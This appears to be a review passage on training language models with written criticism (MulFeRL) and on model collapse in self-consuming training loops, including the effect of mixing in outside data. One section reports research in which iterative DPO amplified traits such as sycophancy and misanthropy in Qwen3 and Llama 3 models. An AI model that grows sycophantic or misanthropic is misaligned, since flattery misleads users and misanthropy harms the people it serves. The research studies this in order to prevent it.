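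Feedback modelling also lets a model write criticism of its own work at inference. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this self-criticism and found larger improvements when training had included the prediction task, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds. This is evidence that the model became better at reviewing and revising its answers, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to an outside comment that contradicted its view.

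To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, they replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Models trained with full criticism generally did better on both first answers and revisions than models trained with only the verdict. The exception was first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves after ordinary two-turn RL, which has no training objective that applies the criticism to first answers. In that case, the type of feedback made little difference.

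In this test, detailed criticism was a better source of training data than a verdict. But changing the feedback during training also changed the models' weights. A direct test of responsiveness has to use one trained model and change only the feedback it reads.

### Regenerating answers when every attempt fails

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models trained with a different method. The model writes eight answers to each question. If some are right and some are wrong, ordinary GRPO updates the model. If all are right, the program skips the question. If all are wrong, GRPO has no signal to learn from, so GPT-4o reviews the answers and combines its criticism into one comment, which identifies the earliest mistake and suggests how to fix it without giving the final answer.

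The model then answers the question again from the beginning, with the comment inserted at the start of its reasoning. The prompt leaves out its earlier answers, except for a line or two that the comment may quote. The model therefore has little opportunity to copy a failed attempt, and such copying was the main cause of repetition in Gumaan's experiments. The program allows two rounds of criticism and makes no update if every answer is still wrong.

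For example, suppose a question asks how many committees of three people can be formed from a group of ten. All eight answers are 720, which is 10 × 9 × 8. The comment explains that this counts the same committee several times, once for each order of its members, and suggests dividing by the number of orders. In the next round, all eight answers are 120. GRPO has no signal from either group alone. MulFeRL therefore pairs each right answer $y^+$ with a wrong answer $y^-$ from the previous round and minimises

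$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+\mid x,c)-s(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are constants, and $s$ measures how much the model has raised an answer's probability relative to a reference model, averaged over the answer's tokens. The loss falls if 120 becomes more likely with the comment in the prompt or if 720 becomes less likely without it. The method can therefore improve both the model's use of criticism and its first answer.

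This comparison is most useful when criticism is very effective. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right after criticism, all eight answers in a group will be right about 43 per cent of the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

### Results without criticism at test time

Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general reasoning. Without outside criticism, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 68.4 per cent after MulFeRL and 61.2 per cent after GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3 per cent after MulFeRL and 39.6 per cent after GRPO.

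The reviewer's quality strongly affected these first answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reviewer, the smaller model scored 61.3 per cent, almost the same as with GRPO. With a frozen copy of itself reviewing, it scored 65.6 per cent, achieving about three fifths of the gain without a stronger teacher.

Some of the rest may come from GPT-4o's knowledge. Training the smaller model directly on GPT-4o's outputs, at about the same GPT-4o cost, gave a score of 66.2 per cent. The prompt format may also contribute. MulFeRL's training prompt instructs the model to write its own warnings and plan where outside criticism would go, although this space starts empty according to the method's description. Writing a plan there could help even without a reviewer. But the format alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since GRPO scored only 58.5 per cent with the same format.

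### Changing the criticism while keeping the weights fixed

Li, Li and colleagues then kept the trained weights fixed and gave each model one more attempt with different kinds of feedback. Full criticism explained the error and suggested a fix. A bare verdict indicated only whether the answer was right. For reversed verdicts, the reviewer wrote its criticism as if right answers were wrong and wrong ones right. Corrupted criticism contained a false diagnosis.

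The table shows how each type of feedback changed the average score, in percentage points, from the score without feedback.

| Model and training | No feedback | Full criticism | Bare verdict | Reversed verdict | Corrupted criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 61.2% | +3.5 | +1.4 | −2.5 | not reported |
| 4B, MulFeRL | 68.4% | +3.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.6% | +4.3 | +1.9 | −1.9 | not reported |
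| 7B, MulFeRL | 46.3% | +5.5 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

All four models responded to the content of the feedback. Full criticism helped more than a bare verdict, and false criticism made the answers worse. A model that ignored its feedback would have scored about the same in every condition.

However, MulFeRL made little difference to how much the 4-billion-parameter model improved when given criticism. Full criticism raised its score by 3.7 points after MulFeRL and by 3.5 after GRPO, which had not trained it on criticism. The MulFeRL-trained model led the GRPO-trained one by 7.1 points without feedback and 7.3 with full criticism, so almost all of its advantage came from better first answers.

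The evidence for improved responsiveness is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 5.5 points from full criticism after MulFeRL and 4.3 after GRPO. In both models, full criticism also removed a larger share of the remaining errors after MulFeRL than after GRPO. The shares were 11.7 and 9.1 per cent for the smaller model, and 10.2 and 7.0 per cent for the larger one. These net figures suggest a modest improvement.

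Li, Li and colleagues tested models on TheoremQA over several rounds of feedback and conclude that models trained with MulFeRL can use outside criticism effectively. These models had the highest accuracy in every round, but they also started higher. With the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of full criticism raised the score of the version trained with MulFeRL by 6.1 points and that of the version trained with GRPO by 6.6. The MulFeRL version's higher final score is therefore not evidence that it used the criticism better.

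Another comparison separates the effect of criticism during training from its effect at test time. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.4 per cent when it received bare verdicts in both training and testing. Training with full criticism but testing with bare verdicts gave 69.1 per cent, and using full criticism in both gave 72.1 per cent. The detail in the criticism added 4.7 points during training and another 3.0 at test time. Much of the 4.7-point gain may again come from better first answers.

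These tests don't include the models before RL, so they can't show whether MulFeRL restored an ability that earlier training had weakened. They also don't include a second attempt with a neutral comment, which would show how much the extra attempt and the new prompt changed the scores by themselves.

### Placing criticism inside the reasoning

MulFeRL inserts the comment into a fixed place at the start of the model's reasoning. To test this choice, Li, Li and colleagues trained another version that received the same comments in an ordinary prompt. The table shows how different kinds of criticism changed each version's score at test time, again in percentage points.

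| Model | Position of the comment | Full criticism | Reversed verdict | Corrupted criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary prompt | +3.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| 4B | Inside the reasoning | +3.7 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 7B | Ordinary prompt | +4.7 | −3.3 | −2.4 |
| 7B | Inside the reasoning | +5.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Placing the comment inside the reasoning helped the models gain more from good criticism and lose less from false criticism. This is better than a general increase in sensitivity, which would have increased both the gain and the loss. Each difference is less than a point, and the averages varied by about 0.4 to 1.1 points between runs, but the direction is the same in every column for both models.

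### The cost of following false criticism

The fall in accuracy after false criticism shows that the models were responding to it, but also that a responsive model can replace an answer with a worse one when a user wrongly rejects it. A useful model therefore needs to respond to criticism and also distinguish sound criticism from false criticism.

The 4-billion-parameter model's TheoremQA results are some evidence of this ability. Reversed verdicts lowered its score by 10.0 points after GRPO but only 3.2 after MulFeRL, although good criticism had helped both versions by similar amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points after GRPO and 2.8 after MulFeRL, so MulFeRL's advantage may not be general.

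Across all eight tests, the smaller MulFeRL model lost 2.2 points after reversed verdicts, a net loss of about 3 per cent of its correct answers. The chemistry model of Aneesh and colleagues abandoned a far larger share, but the net figure may understate how many correct answers the MulFeRL model abandoned, because wrong answers that became right would offset them. The MulFeRL prompt also includes instructions to solve the problem again and use the criticism only as hints. A model can check a mathematical objection by redoing the calculation, but it may have no similar way to check a claim about an obscure fact.

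Whether criticism helps or harms overall also depends on how often it is false. If the effects of full criticism and reversed verdicts averaged in proportion to their frequency, the smaller MulFeRL model would benefit overall as long as fewer than about 63 per cent of comments came from reversed verdicts. That estimate applies only to the kind of false criticism tested here. Someone who argues persuasively for one particular wrong answer could do more harm.

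MulFeRL's training gives the model little direct practice defending a correct answer, because criticism appears only after eight failures. However, an automatic checker assigns the rewards, so following bad advice to a wrong answer earns no reward. If the reviewer misdiagnoses an error and one of the new attempts succeeds by ignoring the advice, GRPO reinforces that attempt. The reviewer's mistakes could therefore teach the model some caution about following criticism.

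Developers could provide this practice deliberately by mixing false criticism of correct answers into the training prompts. They would also need to include valid criticism, because a model that saw only false criticism could earn the same rewards by ignoring every comment.

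## Models retrained on their own output, and the mixing in of outside data

Written criticism adds information that a model's own answers lack. Training a model on text that earlier models wrote adds much less, and sometimes nothing. Some developers do this on purpose, and others do it unknowingly because the web pages they collect contain model-written text. A training process in which each model writes training data for the next is called a self-consuming training loop. The usual remedy is to mix in outside data, which no model in the loop wrote.

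### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose a model writes $M$ texts and the next model learns to reproduce their frequencies exactly. An output with probability $p$ is missing from the sample with probability $(1-p)^M$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the model writes 10,000 texts, the chance that the output is missing is about 37 per cent. The next model gives a missing output a probability of zero, so no later model in the loop will write it.

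The shares of common outputs also change by chance. An answer with a probability of 50 per cent might make up 51 per cent of one sample, and the next model starts from 51. These changes have no preferred direction, but they accumulate until only one output is left. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi prove in *Lost in Retraining* (2025) that an output's chance of being the last one equals its share of the initial data, so an answer that makes up 10 per cent of that data has a 10 per cent chance of replacing all the others.

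This process is slow when the sample size $M$ is large. The probability that two outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/M$ each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds when $M$ is 100 and in about 6,900 when $M$ is 10,000.

A low sampling temperature narrows the output much faster. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds between two possible next tokens to the power of $1/0.8$, or 1.25. If each new model reproduces the sharpened output of the last one, a choice that starts at 60 to 40 reaches about 98 to 2 after ten rounds, even with unlimited samples.

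### Fifty generations of logic expressions

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) describes an early experiment on language models in such a loop. The researchers trained a small model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". The model then wrote 10,000 expressions at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers used these to build the training set for a new model trained from scratch. They repeated this for 50 generations.

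They measured diversity by counting the tokens one must add, delete or change to turn one expression into another, dividing by the length of the longer expression, and averaging over all pairs. They compared four ways of building the next training set. The middle column, calculated from their descriptions, gives the share of the last training set that came from outside the loop.

| Next training set | Outside data in the last set | Diversity lost |
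|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 0% | 100% |
| The previous set, with a tenth replaced by the latest output | 0.6% | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and each generation's output | 2% | 30% |
| The previous set plus new data, of which 90% is the latest output and 10% is fresh | 12% | 22% |

In the first row, every output was the same expression by generation 39. Counting distinct expressions would have revealed the problem late, because the count stayed stable until about generation 10, by which time diversity had already fallen steeply.

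In the first two rows, new data replaces old, so the original set is gradually discarded. In the last row, data accumulates. When Briesch and colleagues kept the old data and added only model output, diversity fell by about 36 per cent. Their training set had the same proportions of original and generated data as the set in the third row, but it grew to about 50 times the size. The similar losses suggest that the share of outside data matters more than the amount of data. When a quarter of each addition was fresh data, diversity fell by about 11 per cent.

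Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data slow the loss of diversity but can't stop it, and they expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every setting. However, the runs with fresh data ended after 50 generations with most of their diversity left, so they don't show this. The main results also come from one run per setting.

Correctness improved while diversity fell. About 20 per cent of the first model's expressions were false, but by generation 6 of the loop without outside data, all were true. The loop had strengthened whatever was most common, as expected of a self-reinforcing model, and had not made the models better at logic. When the original data contained only false expressions, the loop moved towards purely false output in the same way. Of five runs that started from an equal mixture, two shifted towards true expressions, one shifted towards false ones, and two stayed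 balanced for the ten generations tested.

### How mixing closes the gap

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates what mixing does under ideal conditions. Let $P_t$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the next token after round $t$, and let $P^*$ be the corresponding probabilities in the outside data. Suppose each training set contains a share $s$ of outside data, and the rest is the latest model's output. A model that fits this mixture perfectly has

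$$P_{t+1} = s\,P^* + (1-s)\,P_t.$$

Subtracting $P^*$ from both sides gives

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = (1-s)\,(P_t - P^*).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by $1-s$, so $(1-s)^t$ of it remains after $t$ rounds. With $s = 0.1$, $0.9^{10}$ of the gap, or about 35 per cent, remains after ten rounds. For example, if an answer has a probability of 50 per cent in the outside data but only 1 per cent in the model, ten rounds raise the model's probability to about 33 per cent.

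| Share of outside data | Gap left after 10 rounds | Gap left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 6% | almost none |

The share of outside data can shrink over time and still close the gap, as long as the running total of the shares grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap shrinks toward zero, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size.

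The result depends on four assumptions. Samples must be unlimited, so that no rare output goes missing by chance. The model must fit its training data perfectly. The data must include every relevant context, because training on questions about cooking, for example, does not determine how the model should answer questions about law. Finally, the model's outputs in the training set must be sampled from its actual probabilities, not at a lower temperature.

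### Why the 2023 models still lost diversity

Under these assumptions, the models of Briesch and colleagues should have lost nothing. Training began with real data, so the gap was zero from the start, and $P_t$ would have stayed equal to $P^*$ even without fresh data. The measured loss must therefore come from limited samples, imperfect fitting or the sampling temperature.

Limited samples probably explain only part of it. With 10,000 samples per round, a tenth of them from outside, chance would typically move a choice between two equally common options only about one percentage point from an even split. Individual rare expressions could still vanish. The first generation contained false expressions, so the fitting was clearly imperfect.

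The temperature could have had a larger effect. Suppose a choice is split 60 to 40 in the outside data, and each model has unlimited samples, fits them perfectly and writes at a temperature of 0.8. Without outside data, the favoured option approaches 100 per cent. It settles at about 92 per cent if a tenth of each training set is outside data, and at about 74 per cent if a quarter is. In this example, outside data prevents complete collapse but doesn't preserve the original distribution. This is consistent with the smaller losses with more fresh data, but Briesch and colleagues didn't vary the temperature, so its share of the effect is unknown.

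### Accumulated data protect a healthy model and slow a repair

Hardt also analyses pools that keep all earlier data. The model moves more slowly in this case because each round changes only a small part of the pool. If every addition has the same composition, the gap remaining after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-s}$, where $s$ is the share of outside data in each addition. The next table compares the two methods for $s=0.1$ and an initial pool as large as each later addition.

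| Method | Gap left after 10 rounds | Gap left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Train on new data only | 35% | 0.5% |
| Add new data to the pool | 81% | 70% |

This slowness helped in the 2023 experiment because the initial pool contained real data, so keeping it protected diversity. If the initial pool came from a collapsed model, keeping it would preserve the collapse, so a developer who wants to repair such a model should keep the outside data and discard the old output.

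### One outside data point per round

Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, May 2026) drop the assumption of unlimited samples. They study exponential families, which are statistical models completely determined by a limited set of averages. A biased coin is a simple example, because its probability of heads determines everything about it.

In each round, the model produces $M$ data points and an outside source with distribution $q$ adds $m$ more. Maximum likelihood then chooses the new parameters $\theta$ that make all of this data most probable. Without outside data, the averages drift at random until they reach a value they can't leave. In one of the paper's examples, a row of independent magnets that each point up or down always ends with all of them up or all of them down.

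With outside data, the parameters keep moving but need not get stuck. Their long-run distribution is

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, provided that the right-hand side has a finite total. For the magnets, $m=1$ is enough. In a simulation with ten magnets and 50 model-made data points per round, one outside point in each round prevented collapse over ten million rounds.

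$M$ does not appear in the formula, so one outside point can be enough even among a million. As $M$ grows, the point's influence and the random drift it has to counteract both shrink in proportion to $1/M$.

However, preventing collapse is a weak guarantee. If the outside source is a fair coin and supplies one toss per round, the formula implies that the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent in the long run. With 100 outside tosses per round, it typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of 50. One outside point per round also repairs a model very slowly. If each round also includes a million points generated by the model, the mixing recursion implies that the expected gap takes about 700,000 rounds to halve.

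A King's College London press release about the work, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, states that one outside data point prevented collapse in all cases. The 2025 text of the paper makes a more qualified claim, that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on the distribution the data comes from. The paper also reports that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters, prevented collapse for the magnets but not in a model of random counts, where outside data did prevent it.

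The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. The coin model has only one parameter, so a single toss informs it, but a language model has billions, and an outside sentence about cooking may do nothing to restore a lost answer about law. The mathematics also assumes that the data determine every parameter, which isn't true of large neural networks, and it describes the long run, whereas developers retrain a model only a limited number of times. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and that the researchers hope to test larger networks.

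### When retraining amplifies a trait

A loop could also strengthen a particular tendency, such as flattery. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained each successive model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

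In Roe and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiments, each cycle usually restarted from the initial model, so only the generated data carried over. Most traits faded or stayed about the same. The few cases of amplification were fragile. Belief in luck grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When they repeated the later cycles of the 24-example case ten times with different random seeds, the amplification never recurred. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials.

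For DPO, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Here, by contrast, traits grew reliably across many settings when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly removed the amplification. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

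Continued DPO can compound changes in a model because each cycle penalizes movement away from that cycle's starting model rather than from the initial one. If each cycle triples the odds of a flattering answer, the odds after five cycles are 243 times their original value. If every cycle instead restarts from the initial model, each one can only triple the original odds.

Amplified traits usually made the text less coherent. One model that had learned to express a belief in luck ended up writing mostly emojis. Under continued DPO, sentences became much shorter, but coherence scores often stayed high, so a developer might overlook the change. The model's probabilities initially became more spread out as the trait grew stronger, so monitoring output diversity alone could miss this kind of self-reinforcement.

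Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. They also suggest inserting SFT on a fixed, curated dataset between cycles, which would bring in outside data, but they didn't test this. Their datasets were small, and they used only 12 questions to score each trait.

### Several models sharing their output

Real training data contain the output of many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this slows collapse. They divided about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. In each of the next ten rounds, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the copies for further training. They ran the experiment with OPT-125m and GPT-2, which each have about 125 million parameters.

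They measured perplexity on the original test text. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the real next words higher probability. A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best number of models after ten rounds rose from 4 to 16.

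Hodel and West also replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round. This lowered perplexity, mostly for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. Using several models therefore still helped when some original text was mixed in.

Part of the advantage may come from the smaller amount of data per model, because once the generated text is poor, a model that trains on less of it should suffer less damage. Hodel and West give this as one of two reasons. The other is that text from a different model can contain something the receiving model lacks. In follow-up tests, they found that the amount of data could not account for the whole difference.

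The loop was also not fully closed. In every round, the models continued passages from the original Wikipedia text, so outside text kept determining their topics. "Diversity" in the title means the number of models. Perplexity measures how well they predict the test text, not how varied their answers are.

### When users are part of the loop

Mixing in outside data assumes that those data are independent of the model. The lock-in hypothesis, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, casts doubt on this. As Roe and colleagues summarise it, the hypothesis is that models pick up beliefs from their training data and pass them on to users, whose writing then carries the same beliefs into later training data.

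Text written by people is only partly outside data if some of it repeats the model's views. Suppose that a tenth of each training set comes from users, but half of that repeats the latest model's views. The effective share of outside data is then 5 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the gap remains after ten rounds instead of 35. If the model has also changed people's independent beliefs, $P^*$ has moved, and further mixing moves the model toward the new beliefs.

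The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. According to Roe and colleagues, it consists of an analysis of earlier changes to models and a simulation that used in-context learning. Changes after a model update can have other causes, and a simulation can show only that the loop is possible under its assumptions. The experiments on traits are also inconclusive, because no human users took part.

### Whether outside data can repair a collapsed model

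These experiments all tested prevention, and none restored a collapsed model. Briesch and colleagues and Hodel and West added outside data from the beginning of the loop, and Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model before a trait could build up. The mixing recursion also applies to repair, because it holds for any starting model, including one that gives the right answer a probability of zero. The closest evidence that mixing can restore a real collapsed model comes from REDIPO, which retrained narrowed models using answers from their base models.

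Outside data should help where RL fails, because SFT can supply answers that the model no longer produces. But mixing in outside data closes every gap between the model and that data, including the gaps that post-training created on purpose. If the outside data are ordinary web text, enough rounds would turn an assistant back into something like a base model.

The experiments also didn't measure responsiveness to feedback. They measured correctness, diversity, traits, coherence and perplexity, but none involved correcting a model and checking its next answer. The chemistry study by Aneesh and colleagues included that check after training a model on its own output, but didn't test outside data as a remedy.

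In principle, the recursion also covers responses to feedback, if the context includes a question, a wrong answer and a user's correction. Suppose that people in the outside data accept a valid correction 90 per cent of the time, while a collapsed model does so 10 per cent of the time. After ten rounds of retraining, each with one-tenth outside data, the model would accept it about 62 per cent of the time. But this works only if the outside data include people responding to corrections. Wikipedia articles don't, so they could restore a model's range of topics without changing how it responds to corrections. Mixing context-dependent examples into instruction tuning comes closer to what is needed, and annotated pretraining data could help preserve a choice of answers.
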